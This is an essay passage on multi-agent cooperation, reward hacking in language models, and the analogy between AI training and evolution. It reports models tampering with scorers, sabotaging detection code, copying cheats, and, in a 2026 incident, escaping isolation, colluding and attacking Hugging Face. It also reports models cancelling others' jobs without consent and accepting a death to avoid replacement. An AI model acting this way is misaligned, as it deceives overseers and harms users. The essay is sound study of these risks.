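| Groups formed | Reward network | Apples collected by the group |
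|---|---|---|
| At random | None | None in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| By cooperativeness | None | The same |
| At random | One per agent, selected on its own score | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| By cooperativeness | One per agent, selected on its own score | Many more in both |
| At random | One for all five, selected on the group's score | About as many as in the row above |

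A group in Harvest gets 400 when everyone picks as fast as possible. The second row fits the point about learners, since placing cooperative agents together changed nothing while each agent still learned only from its own apples.

The other rows follow the biological condition closely. With separate reward networks and random groups of five, F_ST is about one-fifth, so a network that makes its agent hold back spreads only if the benefit is more than five times what the agent gives up. Grouping similar agents raises F_ST. Giving all five agents the same network raises it to 1, because a network that makes its agents hold back then never competes with a different network in its own group.

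Both successful methods relied on conditions that are rare among animals. Wang and colleagues grouped agents by cooperativeness, ranking them by how much they had cleaned or, in Harvest, by how far they had scored below the average. They kept selfish reward networks out of a generous group by assigning the same network to every player. They point out that their shared networks are not a standard case of group selection, because the pairing of policies with reward networks kept changing. The networks also had perfect information about the other players' rewards.

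Still, the apple-field agents never learned this kind of restraint. In Harvest, agents could give up one point to fine another player 50. Agents in groups with a shared network based on past rewards fined each other less than agents with separate networks did, and they divided the apples very equally.

### One assistant for each user

People now give AI agents tasks that draw on the same budgets and calendars. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. The agents in a team could message each other. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5.

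| Shared resource | What counts as success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

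Some of the behaviour resembles that seen in the earlier experiments. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, much as the beam raised the apple harvest.

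But nobody had trained these agents on the tasks with either an individual or a shared reward, and they were following their users' instructions. The coordinator also differed from the teams in two ways, since it served everyone and had everyone's requests in front of it. In at least 94% of completed runs of the joint orders, the request reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. When the software made agents read their messages before paying, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without that requirement.

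Three instructions, including one to insist on a same-day visit, raised the Opus 5 teams' success at the clinic to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Much of the original gap therefore came from poor procedure, and conflicting interests may explain less of it than the comparison suggests.

### When language models share a stock

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, has groups of language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a similar resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a few models sustained the resource, and most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences. The biologists argued about a different problem, in which an individual gains by taking too much.

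*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave four copies of a model the task of keeping their own electricity running from a shared energy reserve. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal, but overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% higher. The paper calculated that purely self-interested planners would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The models were therefore damaging their own future supply, and a group reward would not necessarily have made them look further ahead.

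Agents can also leave a resource unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each chose between a server with room for six jobs and one with room for two. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents were shown proof that the larger server had recovered from a failure, they all chose it, so six jobs got done instead of the possible eight. Switching to the idle server would have raised a single agent's chance of success from two in three to 100%. Agents running two other models spread out and finished more jobs when each was given a different number, with no instructions for using it.

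Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write and vote on laws for a fishery. In the harshest version, the lake eventually yielded 28 fish a round and each agent needed seven, so it could feed only four. Groups lasted to the end without anyone starving in 2.5% of runs. Two changes each raised this to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. One let the models reason at length, and all 11 successful groups removed members. The other gave the group a common fund at the start, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept everyone and shared out the money. The two changes scored the same because exile did not count as starvation. Wade's vials of beetles had also met one criterion in several ways.

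The condition on *c*/*b* matters most when successful strategies spread. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for a user who was either selfish or concerned for the group. They simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of better-scoring users. The table gives the group's final welfare, from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best).

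| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the better results in small groups for the first and third games, because a small random group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. Smaller groups should help cooperators, but the simple condition doesn't account for the result. Paying into the fund costs 1 and returns 2 to the group in equal shares, so *c*/*b* is one-half, while F_ST in random groups of four is only about one-quarter. Users who always paid should have become less common even in groups of four, yet 40% of users still had the group-minded attitude at the end.

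The games lasted 20 rounds, and many strategies contributed only if enough others had, so contributing could benefit the contributor. Selection was also fairly weak, since even the largest possible difference in score raised the chance of copying another user only from 50% to 73%. In the harvesting game, 84% of users in groups of four ended up with Gemini, about half of them with the selfish attitude, because Gemini's selfish strategies also preserved the resource in small groups.

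How far the damage from overharvesting spreads can matter as much as group size. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) describes a simulation in which populations lasted to the end in 98% of runs when the resource was local. Overharvesters ruined their own surroundings and died out, while restrained harvesters survived and slowly spread. When everyone drew on a single global stock, every population collapsed, after 123 time steps on average. Kerr's prudent phages had also depended on rapacious phages staying near the bacteria they had used up.

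## Reward hacking in language models and whether it was foreseen

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so might disable its own vision. By 2025, language models were tampering with the programs that scored their work. Whether anyone foresaw this depends on whether the forecast had to say that a proxy would fail, when it would fail, or how. Each is harder to predict than the one before. Researchers have been right for years that proxies would fail, and under controlled conditions they can now predict when. They have rarely tried to predict how, and the largest incident of 2026 surprised one of the experts who investigated it.

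### Where the reward comes from

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which an action is a written answer or, for an agent, a series of commands on a computer.

People can supply the reward by rating answers, usually by choosing the better of two. A rater who can't check an answer may prefer one that only looks right, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

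Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model can then score millions of answers. If the longer answer was usually better in the comparisons it was trained on, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

In programming and mathematics, an automatic test can check the result. But a program can pass by containing only the expected outputs, and an agent with access to the test may be able to change it.

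### Models that tampered with their scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on two collections of programming and research tasks. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the first collection, HCAST. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the second, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

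These rates may be too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and had another model flag suspicious runs on HCAST. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, each missed cheating that the other caught.

o3 could also tell that it was cheating. When METR asked whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. The agent in the boat race had no concept of a race, so one could blame its behaviour on ignorance of what the designers wanted. Anyone who explained reward hacking that way would have expected it to fade as models came to understand instructions.

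The general forecast was much better. The 2016 paper had discussed agents that interfere with their own reward. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. The model sometimes went on to rewrite its own reward code, which they had not trained it to do. That experiment came a year before METR's report, but neither paper forecast how often a commercial model would tamper with its reward.

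Forecasts that a model *will* learn to cheat can also be wrong. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the research group's many attempts to get two mid-sized models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

### What spread from cheating at code

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a model about ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because they knew a model could cheat on them.

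The model learned to cheat, as the team expected, but it also began to behave badly in settings unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, and it sometimes reasoned about hiding its real aims while giving an acceptable answer. When the team had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of runs. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

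The team then changed one line of the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The tests and the cheating were nearly the same in both versions, so the reward function alone did not determine how the model behaved elsewhere. What it learned apparently depended on whether the cheating broke a rule.

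The team called this spread surprising, but three months earlier *School of Reward Hacks*, by Mia Taylor and colleagues, had reported that training a model on harmless examples of reward hacking could lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. The spread does not always go so far. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a large set of coding tasks with loopholes. Both reliably learned to cheat and also cheated in a chess test, but the cheating carried over only partially, and the models sometimes ignored obvious shortcuts. Someone who had read only the Anthropic study would probably have predicted worse misbehaviour than this.

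### How far one can optimize against a reward model

The best-known work on when a proxy fails is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

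They did this either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that best-of-*n* sampling leaves the model unchanged.

To measure the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it is

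*KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n*

Let *d* be the square root of this number. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, then follows

*R = d(α − βd)*

Here α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly its errors offset that benefit. The score peaks at α²/4β when *d* = α/2β. For illustration, let α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | KL | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
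| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers yields a third less gain than choosing from 147. The proxy score keeps rising, so someone who watched only that score would not notice the loss.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then ran best-of-*n* up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the results accurately. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which let the researchers estimate the peak for different sizes. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, *d*(α − β ln *d*), but needed much more KL to reach the same point. The KL at which best-of-*n* peaks is therefore not a reliable guide to when to stop reinforcement learning.

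The curves describe averages over many questions, and the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgment. An example in the paper shows both points. A small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest of ten answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 100 was about a tornado, which got a much higher score from the proxy and a much lower one from the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge. A person would probably disagree with that ranking, and the curves cannot show that kind of error.

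### Later revisions of the curve

Later work has extended the result without settling the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn directly from human comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted the results from these methods, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-*n*, fitted about as well.

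Noise in the ratings can make the decline start sooner. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which 25% of the labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree. In that experiment, choosing from more than 16 answers made the results worse.

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons make a better proxy, but they had no clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

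*√min(ln M, K)*

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL the developer allows. If *K* is smaller than ln *M*, the developer is wasting information in the comparisons. If it is larger, the extra optimization has nothing reliable to work with. The allowance for KL should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, which is very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln *M* by only about 40%.

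Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula about data over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three sizes of proxy. With their smallest proxy, √ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and plain ln *M* explained 99.0%. When the labels were noisy, plain ln *M* fit slightly better. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root. They have not yet tested the formula with human ratings or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

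All these curves are smooth because the failures they describe are mostly gradual. Gao and colleagues warned that their formula might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy. o3's tampering with its scorer is much closer to such manipulation than an overlong answer is.

### When cheating takes over in coding tasks

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to forecast this more abrupt kind of failure before training begins. They defined its onset as the first training step at which a model cheats in at least half of its attempts. In their experiments, models that cheated more often at the start did not always reach the onset earlier. The order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task and the learning rate also affected the onset, which could differ even between two runs with identical settings.

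For each task, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the next attempt will be correct, a cheat or something else. At each step it simulates some attempts, then raises or lowers the probabilities for every task according to which attempts earned reward. It learns the size of these effects from real training runs.

The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new combinations of settings.

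| Forecast based on | Typical error in the onset | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs with the same settings | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Chance can easily distort the median of only five runs, so it was not a very strong baseline for judging the simulator. The simulator's forecasts were still useful for choosing the order of training tasks. With four orderings that the team chose using the forecasts, cheating became dominant in real training 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Putting easy tasks first, a common practice, tended to make cheating dominant sooner.

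The researchers had built two loopholes into the tasks, and a detector sorted every attempt into one of the three categories. The simulator could therefore predict when a known kind of cheating would take over, but not reveal a new kind. The same is true of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which researchers gave an automatic judge deliberate biases and recorded when policies began to exploit them. Even the timing depended on the form of the bias, as policies tended to exploit biases about tone and wording early and a bias towards self-praise later.

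### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, which required each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

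The agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They didn't need to steal the answers, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the code for any task. They held back from submitting these codes because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer apparently made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the codes they already had.

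Predicting behavior from the selection criterion worked for the beetles, but it would have missed this attack. Someone who knew OpenAI's actual scoring rule would have expected the agents to submit their codes and stop. The agents' behavior depended on their beliefs about the rule, which came partly from reading a published paper about the test.

The investigation's three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records, and OpenAI restricted them to events up to July 13.

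Some people had come close to predicting this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes an assessment of the most capable models inside four AI companies. The assessment concluded that agents there "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small operation without human knowledge. The forecast specified which agents might misbehave and where, but it did not predict an alliance of agents preoccupied with a scorer.

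In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, lists what she got wrong. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, perhaps leaving each other the occasional note, and that they wanted the answers. She did not expect agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, or to put so much effort into altering the records of their actions.

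Cotra is an expert on this kind of risk. Like Fischhoff's students, she already knew the outcome, yet she still misjudged how the attack had come about. Her account is useful because she wrote down her earlier assumptions, although she did so only after learning that they were wrong.

Readers on the forum LessWrong drew the same distinction when discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One wrote that people had predicted the broad outcome long ago, but admitted to not having predicted the details accurately. Another blamed the test, because 30% to 40% of the programs in it could not be broken into in the required way. Researchers already used impossible tasks to provoke cheating, so this reader thought some kind of trouble was to be expected.

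### Cheating that agents copy from each other

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with one deliberately faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what agents could see of their teammates' work.

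Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

These figures come from one OpenAI model. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

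No training took place, so the agents were not learning in the sense used in earlier sections. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%).

Vaid made unusually specific predictions, recording a numerical range for each expected result before each experiment. Vaid reasoned from research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. Vaid therefore expected agents to copy accepted cheats more than rejected ones, and they did. The same theory implied that a warning from an honest teammate would help least when the cheat had already been accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated in that case, compared with 20% when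 the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted.

So a forecast based on human behaviour succeeded here, whereas biologists had gone wrong when they expected animals to solve famine as people might. But Vaid was predicting how often and under what conditions agents would cheat; the faulty test had already determined how they would do it.

### Previewing the form of a hack

A developer who wants to know how a model will cheat could try weaker optimization first. The simplest way is best-of-*n*, which here means collecting many answers from the model before training and reading the ones that score highest. This should reveal any cheat that the model already produces fairly often.

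Rare cheats are harder to find. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 contains a cheat that earns full reward. A developer who samples 100 attempts has a 1% chance of seeing it. The training runs in *SimHack* averaged roughly 250 attempts per step, so 100 steps would produce about 25,000 attempts, with a 92% chance that at least one contains the cheat. Training can then reinforce the cheat, making it more common.

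Deng and colleagues observed something similar in one setting where the model could see a few example tests. Before training, most programs that passed only those tests were ordinary wrong solutions, and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer. Yet hard-coding eventually dominated. A preview that ranked shortcuts by frequency would have put the wrong one first.

A short trial can also miss cheating that a model needs time to discover. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a hidden way to cheat. Two of the five models never used it. The other three often needed several games to find it, but once they cheated, they almost always cheated again.

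*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether selection itself encourages cheating. At each turn, an agent proposed several actions and a second model chose the most promising. Only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts involved cheating, and selection did not significantly increase the rate. The result is reassuring about this way of running agents, but it provides little evidence about training, because the second model judged apparent progress and could not see the final score.

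EleutherAI has tried to estimate the probability of cheats too rare to sample. Its researchers start the model's reasoning with text that makes cheating more likely, then correct the estimate to account for that text. They hope to see the estimate rise during training before cheating becomes common. But they acknowledge that they may overlook cheats more probable than the ones they measure. The biologists had the same problem when they considered only a short list of outcomes.

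Apparently nobody has published the most direct test. Researchers could show engineers, or language models, a set of training tasks and the scoring code, and ask for a ranked list of the cheats they expect. They could then train a model on the tasks and compare the list with the cheats it learns. This would resemble the proposed experiment with beetle specialists, but training a small model is much quicker than breeding beetles.

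The best early sign of the July attack may have come from OpenAI's own training. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Anyone who read those messages at the time could have predicted that agents would communicate with each other in July, though perhaps not what they would discuss.

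## Where training differs from natural selection

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares AI training to natural selection and concludes that training very capable AI will probably end in disaster. The beetle experiment supports only a much weaker conclusion, that people shouldn't predict what an optimizer will produce by asking what they would like it to produce. Critics have found several differences between training and natural selection, and most of these weaken the book's conclusion more than the one from the beetle experiment.

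Soares makes a similar distinction in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. His modest claim is that people regularly trade off genetic fitness against other things they value. His more controversial claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only the way people value fitness.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online material, gives the reasoning behind the second claim. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters. A squirrel could have hidden nuts because it understood winter and wanted descendants, but that would have taken a sophisticated brain, and selection could much more easily produce an urge to hide nuts. Our liking for sugar was a good enough guide to nutrition until people learned to make sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce similar drives, which raise the score during training but lead to different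 results once the AI has more options.

This argument is about what happens when conditions change. Wade's beetle experiment did not test that, because he selected and counted his beetles in the same kind of vial.

### Genomes and weights

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* sets out the usual comparison. In machine learning, a learning algorithm edits a policy. In evolution, natural selection edits the algorithm that a brain runs. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this puts natural selection at the wrong level. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities.) Pope distinguishes three levels:

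| What it does | In people | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Activations |

Natural selection changes the genome, while gradient descent changes the weights. Children do not inherit their parents' skills or opinions, so each brain has to learn afresh. An ancestor who ate honey and a modern person who eats ice cream are therefore two learners with different experiences. Pope expects them to differ more than a single trained system would between two settings.

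On this account, people seek out ice cream because they have eaten it before and the brain's reward circuits responded. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this is hard, since developers often don't know exactly what a learned reward model rewards.

Pope also points out that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the genes a person passes on both directly and by helping relatives. Selection therefore could not make them want fitness itself. A language model does have concepts of kindness and helpfulness, and training might strengthen the influence of those concepts on its behavior.

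Defenders of the comparison can reply that our ancestors understood what grandchildren were. Wanting as many as possible would have served fitness better than a sweet tooth, yet few people plan their lives around that goal. This reply doesn't refute Pope's point, because a genome has no simple way to refer to an idea that each brain learns for itself, whereas gradient descent can alter the weights that store the idea.

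It shows only that training *could* make a model act on its concept of helpfulness. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the training data fit "be helpful" and "get people to call you helpful" equally well, and a language model has both concepts. They also give an example of a model that had the right concept and did not act on it. ChatGPT could explain that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, but it still encouraged such delusions in some long conversations.

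The two sides also disagree about how much we can learn about one process from another. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist uses evolution because it is the only known case of an optimizer producing general intelligence. The pessimist grants that gradient descent is different but thinks the differences don't affect the conclusions. In a discussion of *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope argues that we can't learn anything about most facts from most others, just as we can't learn about North Korea's nuclear weapons from the dust on a pillow.

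That goes too far, since natural selection and reinforcement learning both keep what scores well, and some conclusions depend only on this shared feature. Wade's slow-growing beetles and OpenAI's circling boat both met a criterion in ways an observer might not have expected, while still in the conditions under which they were selected or trained. Pope's objection doesn't affect these cases, but it weakens predictions that trained systems will change as much in new surroundings as human diets have.

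### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, rejected the assumption that a trained agent wants reward in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The assumption is easy to make because textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions a related assumption, that we can think of every goal as maximizing some reward signal.

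Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to it, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why it should then want to press the button, because training has strengthened decisions about trash and none about the button. A robot that cares about clearing trash might even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would make it care about buttons.

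Turner counts a system as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Pope reports a related observation about language models, which learn to predict text. When a prompt tells them they can influence their future training data, they don't simply choose the text that would be easiest to predict.

Turner uses evolution as evidence that training on reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, since selection for fitness did not produce animals that pursue fitness. Training favours pursuing anything that reliably coincides with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

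Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same ambiguity when they say that the data don't distinguish being helpful from being rated helpful. Turner therefore agrees with them that nobody can infer a system's aims from its selection criterion. He disagrees with people who argued that reinforcement learning is dangerous because it produces reward-maximizers by definition.

Turner limited the 2022 argument to certain training methods, but it has met objections even for those methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* raises the case of meta-learning, in which a network that trains on many tasks develops a learning procedure. If the network receives its past rewards as input, a good procedure for an unfamiliar task is to try things and repeat whatever earned reward. A network that learns this procedure comes close to pursuing reward itself.

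Turner has also withdrawn one argument. In the 2022 essay, Turner assumed that an agent would not yet have learned about reward early in training, when its main motives form. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it from the beginning. In a follow-up essay, Turner calls reward optimization more likely than it seemed in 2022, partly because models are also trained on many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward.

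In the follow-up, Turner still defends the main claim by distinguishing reward optimization from specification gaming. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to pass, but this doesn't show that it values reward for its own sake. As evidence, he notes that the model in Anthropic's 2024 experiment rewrote its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

That figure comes from one older model. Newer models have tampered with their scoring programs far more often, but tampering doesn't reveal a motive either. A model might change a scorer because it interprets the task as getting a passing score. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how their scorer worked are a harder case for Turner, but nobody had given them a clear choice between the score and the task.

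None of this makes reward hacking harder or rarer. A model that fakes tests fails a developer who wants working software, whether or not the model was pursuing reward.

### A search that starts from human text

Unlike Wade's beetles, which had no human ideas about how to keep a population small, a language model starts with many human ideas about how to do almost anything. Pope argues that training can most easily instil a tendency when there are many examples of it, and human writing contains many examples of people acting on human values. If a model tries human-like solutions first, people should be able to predict what it will learn more accurately than what beetles will evolve.

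*What Values May an AI Learn?* accepts part of this. It says that starting from human reasoning probably contributes a lot to current models being mostly nice, but that the effect may fade as developers add more reinforcement learning.

A simple calculation illustrates how much a head start matters. Suppose a model's first attempts at a task contain one cheat for every 10,000 honest solutions, and each round of training multiplies the frequency of each according to the reward it earns. If both earn the same reward, the ratio never changes and honest solutions stay dominant. If cheats earn slightly more, so that the ratio of cheats to honest solutions rises by 5% each round, cheats become as common as honest solutions after 189 rounds. Starting from one cheat in a million delays this only until round 284. These numbers are only an illustration, because real networks learn general habits and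 not just separate answers. Developers can also penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, which preserves some of the head start's effect however long training lasts.

In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their reply to the argument from human text with "Yes, but this doesn't help much." Monkeys at typewriters are vastly more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* with the typos corrected than the works of Shakespeare, but they will produce neither. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that caring about people in exactly the right way is a similarly narrow target.

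The comparison assumes the point in dispute. Monkeys type at random, while a language model can write passable blank verse because training on text has made such verse far more likely. Whether training on human text also makes decent values likely enough depends on how exact those values have to be, and the comparison doesn't help us estimate that.

A better reply is that imitating a trait is different from having it. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not get drunk. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* adds that love and friendship evolved among hunter-gatherers who had to cooperate, compete and find mates, and AI training involves nothing similar. So differences between evolution and training can also be reasons for pessimism.

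Optimists point to how the models behave. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a forum post from late 2025, observes that developers keep applying more reinforcement learning and the models are still "really nice and somewhat naive". In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model with strange drives would also be pleasant in ordinary use, because developers train it to be. They suggest looking at unusual situations instead, such as an Anthropic test in which nine of ten models acted as if willing to let a person die to avoid being replaced or changed. The scenario was invented, and the models may have been playing a part, as Yudkowsky and Soares partly acknowledge.

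Some of their examples are alien, such as the gibberish that models produce when left to talk to each other, or the bad GPT-5 prose that other models praise. But blackmail, flattery, and apologizing for cheating before cheating again are familiar human vices. These count against the view that models are reliably nice, but they support using human intuition to predict how models behave.

Human writing describes many people who cheat on tests, so someone who asks what a person desperate for a high score would do may forecast a language model's behavior quite well, as Vaid did with research on rule-breaking. Asking what a conscientious employee would do is closer to the reasoning of the biologists who expected restraint. The narrow lesson still applies to language models, even though human psychology predicts them far better than it predicts beetles.

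### Breeders who can change the rule

Nobody supervises natural selection, whereas a developer can inspect a model, stop the training and write a new reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that this makes training more like breeding dogs than like natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue similarly in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. A summary of *The Selfish Machine* calls the difference between blind and guided selection the most important one. Darwin used the same contrast in *On the Origin of Species*, where he discussed breeders before turning to nature.

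The AI researcher Paul Christiano has imagined breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction. He expects this would probably work across the range of behaviour we see in people today. He thinks it might keep working far beyond that range if the friendliest and cleverest people kept supervising the programme.

Defenders of the original comparison have replied that selection leaves a trait free to vary if it doesn't affect which individuals reproduce. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can barely tell orange from green. Bulldogs struggle to breathe because people bred them for their faces.

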